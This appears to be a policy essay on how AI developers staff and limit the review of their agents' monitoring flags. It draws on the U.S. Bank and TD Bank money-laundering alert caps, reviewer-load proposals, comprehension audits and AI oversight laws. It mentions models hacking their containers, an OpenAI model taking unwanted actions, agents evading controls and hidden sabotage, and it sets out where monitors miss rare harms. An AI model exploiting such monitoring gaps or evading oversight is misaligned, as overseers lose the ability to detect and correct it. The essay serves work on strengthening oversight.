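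Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Postponing one training run doesn't stop a company's other research, and its rivals keep training. The estimate supports critics who think the delay does little to slow AI down. But if Anthropic's own progress slips by only a few days, it could also wait longer than Amodei suggests without losing much progress. The company still gets six weeks to improve security before it has a more capable model to protect.

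Spending on monitoring grew while competition was intense, and none of the evidence so far shows a developer cutting its monitoring because a rival had moved ahead. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI paused out of self-interest, since models that hack their own containers are less useful and create legal liability. thezvi replies that OpenAI had long been less cautious than even its own interests required.

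Saxe's explanation fits the timing well. When misbehavior disrupts research or harms another company, a developer has a business reason to pay for monitoring. That reason is much weaker when the harm is rare, hard to notice or mostly borne by others, so competition is more likely to reduce spending on monitoring for it. Anthropic noticed no harm from the contractor gap during the eleven months it lasted, so nothing prompted the company to look for it sooner.

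### Before or after harm

Both companies spent substantial sums before the July disclosures. In early April, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority, acting on its own forecast that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defenses. It reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers away from training and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

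On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions. The company built new tests based on those failures, along with a monitoring system for the model. roon, an OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, said the company had taken down "a well loved system" and that this hurt its internal progress.

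Developers extended their monitoring of cybersecurity tests only after models had harmed outsiders. Anthropic says its earlier monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had not used its behavior monitors on the tests because it considered other work riskier. Both companies could spend money before any harm occurred on the dangers they ranked highly, but their largest gaps were in work they considered less risky.

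The November delay is the best evidence of a change, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But it came only a few months after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic alone decides when its standard has been met. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the earlier pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

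The spending will be harder to justify if months pass without another serious incident. A manager who sees mostly false alarms and a 20% computing bill may conclude that the company is monitoring too much, although a monitor that protects against rare disasters would produce the same record in most months.

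## U.S. Bank and TD Bank: alert limits set by staffing and cost

In 2018 US authorities penalized U.S. Bank for limiting its money-laundering alerts to roughly what its staff could review. An audit budget in AI control similarly ties the monitor's threshold to review capacity. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2024, had held its compliance budget flat and left most of its transactions unmonitored. The court papers quote internal memos and messages that show managers' reasons as well as the numbers.

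The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to look for signs of money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). They must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A large bank uses software that checks transactions against rules and raises an alert when a transaction matches one. An analyst checks the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation, which may end in a suspicious activity report. A report requires only a reason for suspicion, so it doesn't prove a crime. In AI control terms, the alert corresponds to a flag and the analyst's check to an audit.

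### A fixed number of alerts at U.S. Bank

In 2004 U.S. Bank, later the country's fifth largest, began using software that scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a risk threshold. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018), U.S. Bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

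The bank usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators should spend their time on a second tool, a set of 22 rules that was better at finding suspicious activity. That was reasonable, but the bank also capped alerts from the six rules that generated the most alerts.

A quota keeps the workload steady whatever customers do. If the number of suspicious transactions doubles, the software still produces 500 alerts, so the score a transaction needs to trigger one goes up without anyone deciding to raise it.

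Two other practices reduced the work. After an account set off an alert, no rule could trigger another alert on it for 90 days. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a 2013 review of three rules, which found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. For wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers had such alerts, a count that may include duplicates, and staff reviewed fewer than 100. That is under 0.2%, about the same as the share of flagged transcripts that Anthropic's researcher was reading in full in February 2026.

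U.S. Bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32, and competitors were hiring them away with better pay. In December 2009, the head of the anti-money-laundering program sent the chief compliance officer projections of how the work had grown since 2007. Suspicious activity reports were up 47%, law enforcement inquiries 123% and recommendations to close accounts 160%, while staffing was up 15.6%. He called the staff "stretched dangerously thin." Several months after he sent a second memo, the bank hired two more investigators.

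In July 2010 the same man's employees proposed tracking all subpoenas and similar legal demands. They expected this to produce 340 alerts a month. He replied that it was not practical until he had the staff to handle the alerts.

### Testing just below the limit

From at least 2007, the bank had a good way to measure what it was missing. Investigators reviewed a sample of alerts just below the thresholds, which nobody would normally have opened. The share that led to a suspicious activity report showed what the bank would gain by lowering a threshold slightly. If almost none did, the threshold was probably low enough.

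By October 2009 the investigators had tested 47 of these alerts and filed reports on 17, or 36%. (The memo reporting these numbers miscalculates the rate as 26%.) Even with so small a sample, the 95% range is roughly 24% to 50%, so the limits were clearly too tight. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests wrote that average rates for the four rules tested had been between 30% and 80% over the past year. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. Two or three more reviews at U.S. Bank would have produced another report, compared with about 1,250 audits to find one real problem in the earlier AI example.

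An AI developer could run the same test on its monitors. In the earlier example, auditing 1,000 random unflagged actions had about a 0.2% chance of finding a missed harmful action. If that action was among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold, auditing 1,000 of those at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. But the test can't find harmful actions that the monitor scored very low, so a developer also needs random sampling of the kind OpenAI uses behind its probes.

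Employees at U.S. Bank wanted to lower the thresholds but didn't have enough investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The official reason, recorded in the minutes, was that most of the customers in question would eventually cross the threshold anyway. In the small sample behind that claim, fewer than half did. The Justice Department concluded that the bank stopped mainly because the tests showed a high rate of suspicious activity that it was not addressing. The employee who wrote the minutes left this reason out, partly because he knew the bank's regulator could ask to see them.

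Reviewing 47 alerts costs very little, but acting on the result was expensive. Once the tests stopped, nobody had a current figure showing a need for more staff.

A new head of the program arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly quota. In February 2013 employees replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which they set so that the software would still raise about 500 alerts a month. An outsider who saw only the new thresholds might have assumed they reflected risk. The caps on the six rules stayed until 2014.

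### What the look-back found

U.S. Bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned the bank against basing its monitoring on staffing levels. Bank officials did not disclose this practice, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The chief compliance officer also removed references to the alert limits from a presentation for the chief executive. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits.

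The OCC then required look-backs, in which the bank reanalyzed past transactions without the old limits. These produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719,465,772. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports, or 72%, to suppressed alerts. Another 162 concerned high-risk customers, and 431 concerned money transfers through an outside company, transfers the bank had not monitored when the sender wasn't a customer. Each look-back covered only six months, while the limits had lasted for years, so the bank probably missed many more suspicious transactions.

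About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests. The tests had covered only the activity closest to the limits of four rules, while the look-back went further below those limits and included other gaps in monitoring. A high rate just below a threshold is therefore a good reason to lower the threshold, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how many problems there are further down.

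The 24,179 alerts come to about 4,000 a month. If each took two hours, reviewing them would have required about 50 more full-time investigators, more than the bank employed at the time. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, and it had spent more than $200 million on improvements since 2015. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* cites an industry specialist who says banks sometimes hire contractors quickly after an order like this, then start letting people go once business returns to normal.

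The penalties totaled $613 million. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, prosecutor Geoffrey Berman said the bank had run its program "on the cheap." The bank may not have saved money overall, though. If 200 more investigators had cost $100,000 each per year, the bank would have spent $120 million on them from 2009 to 2014, about a fifth of the penalties. On those assumptions, the limits would have paid off for a bank that estimated its chance of being caught at less than about 20%. The penalties for the limits alone were smaller, because part of the $613 million was for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who laundered the proceeds of illegal payday loans.

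### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year. Executives called this a "flat cost paradigm." According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), the document setting out the criminal charges, TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018. The US bank's profits rose about 26% over the same period.

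TD saved the most work by limiting which transactions it monitored. From about 2011, its software skipped domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, an electronic payment network, as well as most checks and transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 1, 2018, and April 12, 2024, this left 92% of transactions unmonitored, or more than 14.6 billion. They were worth over $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Some were low-risk, and the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250, compared with about $5,100 for the average monitored one.

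Employees proposed monitoring the clearinghouse transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, and managers refused each time. Leaving a whole type of transaction unmonitored saves more than raising a threshold. It is also harder to notice, because the transactions produce no alerts to add to a backlog, and there are no alerts just below a threshold to test.

Some of the monitoring TD did have was of little use. In 2020 it added Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, to two existing rules. Those rules flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Because TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, ordinary Zelle use could rarely trigger them. Bank executives still told the OCC in 2021 that they were monitoring Zelle with these rules.

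From 2014 to late 2022, TD added no new rules and removed at least nine. In 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff had trouble focusing on high-risk customers. TD's underspending on the software was therefore also wasting its reviewers' time.

Senior executives at TD knew about the U.S. Bank case. One of them told an internal committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, did a lot of work below each threshold to see whether it was missing reports. In fact, TD had effectively stopped such testing by the start of 2018, and it tested only one of about 40 rules between then and 2022. Both banks gave up a fairly cheap way to find out whether their limits were too tight.

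Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. The largest network deposited huge amounts of cash at branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. In 2011 TD had switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Better software would have helped, but branch employees had also seen the cash being deposited.

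The penalties for both banks overlap, because the authorities credited some payments to one another:

| Authority | U.S. Bank, 2018 | TD Bank, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $528 million | $1.89 billion |
| FinCEN | $185 million | $1.3 billion |
| OCC | $75 million | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million | $123.5 million, credited by the Justice Department |
| Total after overlaps | $613 million | About $3 billion |

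TD's criminal penalty was exactly $1,886,945,780.40, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The combined figure comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

The OCC (2024) also capped TD's assets, which limits the bank's growth. A fine reduces the benefit of past savings, while a cap helps keep the volume of work from growing beyond what staff can check. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a limit on how much work its agents may do.

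### How too little auditing can add work

At both banks, managers treated review as a cost to limit. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a setting in which more auditing can reduce total human work. A payments company wants software to approve low-risk payments. Under Deng's method, it may automate approval of payments in a range of risk scores only when random audits show, with enough confidence, that at most a set share of them is fraudulent. People decide all other payments.

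Deng tested this on several public datasets, with simulated audits and simulated delays before the truth about each payment became known. In a dataset of online payments called IEEE-CIS, the limit was 2% fraud among approved payments and the delay was three days. The total share of payments that people had to review was lowest when they audited 10%. Because people see every payment that the software doesn't decide, plus the audited share of the rest, the total can be split into two parts:

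| Audit rate | Payments that people decide | Audits of automated decisions | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits provide too little evidence to approve some payments automatically, so people have to review them. Doubling the rate to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of audits but removes 8.5 points of other review. Doubling it again adds about nine points of audits and removes fewer than three points of other review, because the software already handles most of the payments it safely can. The best rate varied with the dataset and the delay.

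This method would be hard to apply to rare harm by AI agents. If every audit is clean, it takes 149 to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. (Deng's tests need more because they check many thresholds at once.) The team of five in the earlier example, doing 1,200 audits a week, would need 48 years for three million.

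Evidence also goes out of date. With no allowance for change, Deng's method automated 84.4% of the online payments. With an allowance for the risk to rise each day by 1% of the permitted limit, the share fell to 53%, and at 5% a day the method automated nothing. AI developers replace their models every few months, and audits of an old model may reveal little about how its successor behaves.

In Deng's study, too little auditing adds work because unproven cases go to a person. U.S. Bank had no such rule, so a transaction stood if nobody reviewed its alert. Most AI monitoring also lets an action stand when nobody reads the flag. Auditing less then saves work, at least until someone orders a look-back, which is a review of past activity. U.S. Bank's look-back covered 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary accounts alone.

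### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

AI developers face similar pressure on review capacity, and it is probably stronger. At U.S. Bank, reports grew about three times as fast as staff over two years. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on AI rose by 62% in one month.

Misses are also hard to see in both settings. Money launderers don't report that a bank overlooked them, and U.S. Bank kept its alert limits for at least five years before the OCC found them. Anthropic's filters for contractors were off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

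Banks, however, have a specific legal duty to monitor, while the laws on AI developers are much newer. Banks also have examiners who can ask for minutes and test results, and FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. Examiners can still miss such caps for years. The OCC asked U.S. Bank for an independent check of its software in 2008 but didn't discover the limits until 2014. Examiners eventually forced the bank to review past transactions and hire more staff. AI developers have been more open in one respect, because Anthropic disclosed how few transcripts its staff read, while U.S. Bank hid its limits.

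Another difference is that everyone knows money launderers exist. Banks sometimes learn of them from the police, as TD did with one of its three networks, and U.S. Bank's tests kept finding activity it should have reported. A similar test of 47 agent transcripts would probably find no sabotage. That would show only that the rate in the tested group was below about 6%, which is almost no reassurance when sabotage might occur once in a million transcripts. AI developers therefore depend much more on planted examples.

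This also makes staff-based limits easier to defend at an AI developer. A bank has no good excuse for leaving alerts unread when one in three of those just past its limit would lead to a report. But if only one in several thousand of the flags just past a developer's limit is a real problem, hiring people to read them may be a poor use of money.

Software can probably do more of the review at an AI developer than at a bank. U.S. Bank's investigators had to work through each alert themselves, whereas OpenAI's investigating agents do much of that work before a person gets involved. A low ratio of reviewers to transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than U.S. Bank's low ratio of investigators to alerts. But the developer then needs people to test the models that do the reading, and to retest them whenever the agents or the monitors change. TD did not substantially update its rules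 for almost nine years, even as its customers took up new ways to pay.

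## Laws and proposals on how much must be reviewed

TD Bank's managers repeatedly refused proposals to monitor more transactions. Oversight can also weaken without any such refusal, through decisions that each seem sensible. In June 2026, researchers from Oxford, SaferAI (a nonprofit that works on AI risk management) and elsewhere described how this could happen at an AI developer. The laws on AI developers would do little to reveal such a decline, because they rarely set how much of the AI agents' work people must check.

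### How oversight weakens gradually

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a generic developer on what AI companies have published about their safeguards. They then applied three methods that engineers use to find hazards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a method for checking whether a plan makes someone responsible for each control and gives that person the information needed to use it. The companies' published frameworks named a role that could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but did not name anyone who could withdraw that approval, although someone may hold that power in practice.

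Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to map who controls what and identify how each control could fail to prevent harm. For instance, a correct order to shut down an agent might come too late because the alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is used to examine whether ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a failure even when the controls work as designed. The account of gradual weakening comes from this method. Over weeks and months, staff let exceptions to the agents' permissions accumulate, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of AI-written code grows. Productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agents encourage all of these decisions, so the controls weaken together.

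Weakening checks matter a great deal when a company relies on several layers of them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, only 0.1% get past all three. If each check weakens until it misses 20%, 0.8% get through, eight times as many. If the checks also come to miss the same changes, as many as 20% could get through.

Removing rules that have caught nothing is riskier than it looks. If a rule is meant to catch an event that happens once every two years on average, it has about a 78% chance of catching nothing in six months, even if it works perfectly.

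Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that this drift is happening. They worked from descriptions of how companies intend to operate, and the functional method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. They also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary data isn't public. But parts of their account resemble earlier cases, in which Anthropic's staff updated their filters without checking the effect on recall and TD removed at least nine rules.

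Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied more than 2,000 open-source repositories connected with AI in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Multiplying these figures suggests that, very roughly, reviewers were writing as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, and companies may review their private code differently.

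### Two levels of disclosure

Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report operational figures regularly, because a single inspection can't reveal a slow decline. The figures would include monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of AI-written changes relative to review capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

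Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the public would get totals or redacted figures. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence.

The ratio of work to reviewers would be especially useful. For instance, it would show how much the share of flags read by Anthropic's staff had fallen while they kept reading about 50 transcripts a week.

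### A maximum load per reviewer

A developer could also limit the ratio directly. Without such a limit, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when the work exceeds the staff's capacity, reviewers usually keep going but spend less time on each item and become more lenient.

The results can look like an improvement. If reviewers check 1,000 outputs, 1% of which contain an error, and catch 80% of the errors, they catch eight and miss two. If the volume triples and the rushed reviewers catch only 40%, they catch 12 and miss 18. A manager who sees only the caught errors would see a 50% increase, while the number missed has risen ninefold.

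*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes a maximum load for reviewers that would vary with the level of risk. Signs that reviewers are close to the maximum include the age of the queue, the time they spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent, and the share of planted errors they catch.

The institute gives no figure for the maximum load, and the right one probably varies with the work. But an organization could find it using the institute's proposed test of reviewers, which takes past cases, establishes the right answers with ample time, and compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The organization could then set the maximum at the highest load where reviewers still catch nearly as much as the review with ample time did.

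Planting errors takes little time. If 2% of a reviewer's 240 weekly audits contain planted errors, the reviewer sees about 62 of them in a quarter. If the reviewer catches 80%, the margin of error on that catch rate is about ten percentage points either way. For a team of five, the margin is between four and five points, which is small enough to notice a serious decline.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer more cases can make the outcome worse, because each case uses up attention and encourages automatic approval. This argument rests on a theoretical model of reviewers, and Layman and Roden's short experiment did not clearly confirm it. In the theoretical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers check fewer AI outputs when work is piling up behind them. A limit on audits alone might therefore fail, since a reviewer could stay under it by letting more items through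 unchecked.

Reviewers also need to see some normal work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people who handle only rare anomalies may forget what ordinary behavior looks like, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms in 1983. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving a proportion of decisions for people. This uses some review capacity but may keep the remaining reviews useful.

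### Random audits of what staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting AI-made research to what the people responsible for it can explain. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and calls in those people at short notice. They answer questions about its design, behavior and results for up to about 90 minutes, without help from an AI. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer. They don't have to explain model behavior that no one in the field can explain.

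If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. A team that let agents produce more than it could follow would therefore have to slow down, much as it would under a reviewer limit.

Auditors would choose some work because it looked risky and some at random. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The number needed for a 99% chance rises steeply as failures become rarer:

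| Share of work that would fail | Random audits needed | Meeting time at 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 26 hours |
| 10% | 44 | 66 hours |
| 5% | 90 | 135 hours |
| 1% | 459 | 689 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 hours |

A large developer can afford 17 audits every three months, and these would almost certainly reveal that staff had stopped understanding a quarter of their work. The audits are much less useful for confirming that staff do understand their work. Even if staff passed all 17, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognized only half, the developer would need 35 audits to have the same chance of detecting the problem.

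Random audits are therefore good at finding a common weakness but, as in the earlier examples, nearly useless for finding a rare act of sabotage. Staff might also understand a piece of work well and still not know about a flaw that an agent had hidden in it. The audits can show whether anyone would be in a position to notice such a flaw.

No AI developer has tried comprehension audits, and the grading standards are immature. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding penalties. They acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and they think external mandates would be the strongest protection.

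### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that ties safeguards to what its models can do. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe four levels of detection measures, based on how well a model can evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how much harm it could do. Under the plan, reviewing transcripts after a delay is acceptable for low-risk, reversible actions, but the system must step in before the most dangerous actions happen.

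This gives the company a reason to reconsider its safeguards whenever it adopts a more capable model. Carlucci and colleagues describe the switch as a sudden form of the drift problem, because the monitors are still suited to the old model.

Google DeepMind measures coverage, recall and time to response, but Shah and Flynn set no targets for them. None of the three directly measures false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall, and its false alarms would show up only in the response time, as people fell behind. They would show up there only if the company measures the time until a person responds, not just the time until an automated system does.

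Google DeepMind has used a prototype to analyze a million coding tasks and pass suspicious findings to people. Most flags came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or tried too hard to complete a task. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that the company labels the roadmap "v0.1" and says a significant part of it is already in place.

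The plan relies heavily on AI supervisors, which makes it easier to scale than human review. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song objects that the plan fails if a monitor protects the model it is watching. Cost may also become a limit. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as expecting that overseeing agents will take "increasingly costly measures."

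### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must also provide quarterly summaries of those risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, it also requires safety frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

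None of these duties sets a minimum for monitoring coverage or staffing, a limit on false alarms, or a share of flags that people must read. A developer that read five transcripts a week instead of 50 could still meet the reporting deadlines. It might also have less to report, because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a developer that reads fewer transcripts will probably discover fewer incidents. SB 53 also penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to leave out specific review figures.

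Illinois's audits could help if auditors examine how the monitoring works in practice. But without a legal minimum for review, they have to judge the amount against the company's own promises or a professional standard that hardly exists yet.

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating review itself. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and understand their capabilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that it is vague about how deep this understanding must be. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of reviewers or a time per decision. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, but a developer's internal coding agents would usually fall outside these rules.

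Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data, such as a face, at least two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is feasible for a modest number of matches, but applying the same rule to a million agent actions a week, at ten minutes per check, would take more than 8,000 full-time reviewers.

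The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the company decides how to organize and staff this work. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, three new models could come out between annual audits.

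In September 2026 California began regulating AI auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 create a state register and independence rules, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require any developer to be audited. An audit may help a company limit its legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order to bring some deadlines forward and consider placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

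Laws can constrain staffing without setting a minimum ratio of reviewers to alerts. US banking law sets no such ratio, yet the authorities penalized U.S. Bank for capping its alerts based on staffing levels. Enforcement required examiners who had access to internal records and the power to act on what they found.

### Outside evaluators and who pays them

Some developers are now admitting outsiders voluntarily. Amodei promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would offer similar access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and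 METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three access levels need approval to publish.

If all six only read transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would read 1,440 a week, about 1.4% of the roughly 100,000 weekly flags that Pistillo and colleagues estimated. They could do more good by planting test cases and checking the company's figures. With this level of access, they could also serve as the confidential auditor that Carlucci and colleagues propose.

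Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, which don't choose their examiners, AI developers choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for in-house AI safety evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. METR uses its own funding and takes none from AI companies, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

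More than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so Accenture seems to fail the first condition.

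In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) repeat the standard warning from accounting, that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that an evaluator can also lose independence by relying on one client for most of its contracts or by hoping for a job there. Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but someone would still have to decide who gets the money.

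Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who fear being fired may tell evaluators less.

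### The case against fixed quotas

The laws set no minimum, but a legislator could add one, such as human review of 1% of transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Reading 1% of them at ten minutes each would take roughly 2,000 to 4,000 full-time reviewers, nearly all of whom would see only harmless work. A quota that matched the 50 transcripts people actually read would be about 0.0001% and would provide little reassurance.

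The right amount of review also varies between systems and changes as they improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A fixed share would be too high for some systems and too low for others. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, made a related argument about timing. It opposed California's audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

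Quotas may also reward shallow review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. They had run generic checks, which would have counted toward a quota, instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

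A reviewer under pressure to meet a quota can read twice as many transcripts by spending half as long on each. If all transcripts are equally likely to contain a problem, the reviewer finds more problems this way only if their chance of recognizing one stays above half its former level. That chance must stay even higher when a filter has put the most suspicious transcripts first, because the extra transcripts are less likely to contain a problem.

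These objections are strongest against requiring the same review percentage for all AI activity. Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal to monitor agents according to risk would allow close review of the few that can do the most damage. A limit on each reviewer's load also avoids part of the problem, since a company can't meet it by having reviewers read faster.

Regulators could instead require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors while handling their normal workload. This would measure what reviewers find and let each company choose its own mix of staff and software. A company that wrote its own tests could make them easy, so outside evaluators would need to write the tests and replace them as the agents change.

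## What the safety–usefulness tradeoff leaves out

Researchers usually compare control methods by how much harm they prevent and how much they reduce useful work. The researchers set the audit budget before the test and keep it fixed. At the banks and AI developers described so far, the budget depended on hiring, the volume of work and managers' decisions, so the method that performs best in the comparison may not be the best one for a company.

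### How researchers draw the tradeoff

To place a method on the chart, researchers have an agent do ordinary tasks under that method. They divide the number it completes by the number an agent completes without any controls, which gives the share of useful work kept. Then they run an agent that tries to do harm and count how often the method stops it. In both rounds, people may audit only a fixed share of the actions, such as 2%.

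Each method is a point on the chart. If method A prevents 80% of the harm and keeps 95% of the work, while method B prevents 70% and keeps 90%, this evidence gives no reason to choose B. A third method that prevents 90% of the harm but keeps only 75% of the work is harder to compare with A, because someone has to decide how much work is worth losing to prevent more harm.

Pramod and colleagues use a simpler version. They assume the organization has a fixed false-positive budget of 10% of harmless transcripts and look for the monitor with the highest recall within it. Every monitor is allowed to disrupt the same share of harmless work, so the ranking depends only on recall.

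### The framing trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd et al., 2019) criticizes research on fair machine learning for falling into the *framing trap*, which means modeling a piece of software but leaving out the people and institutions that determine its effect.

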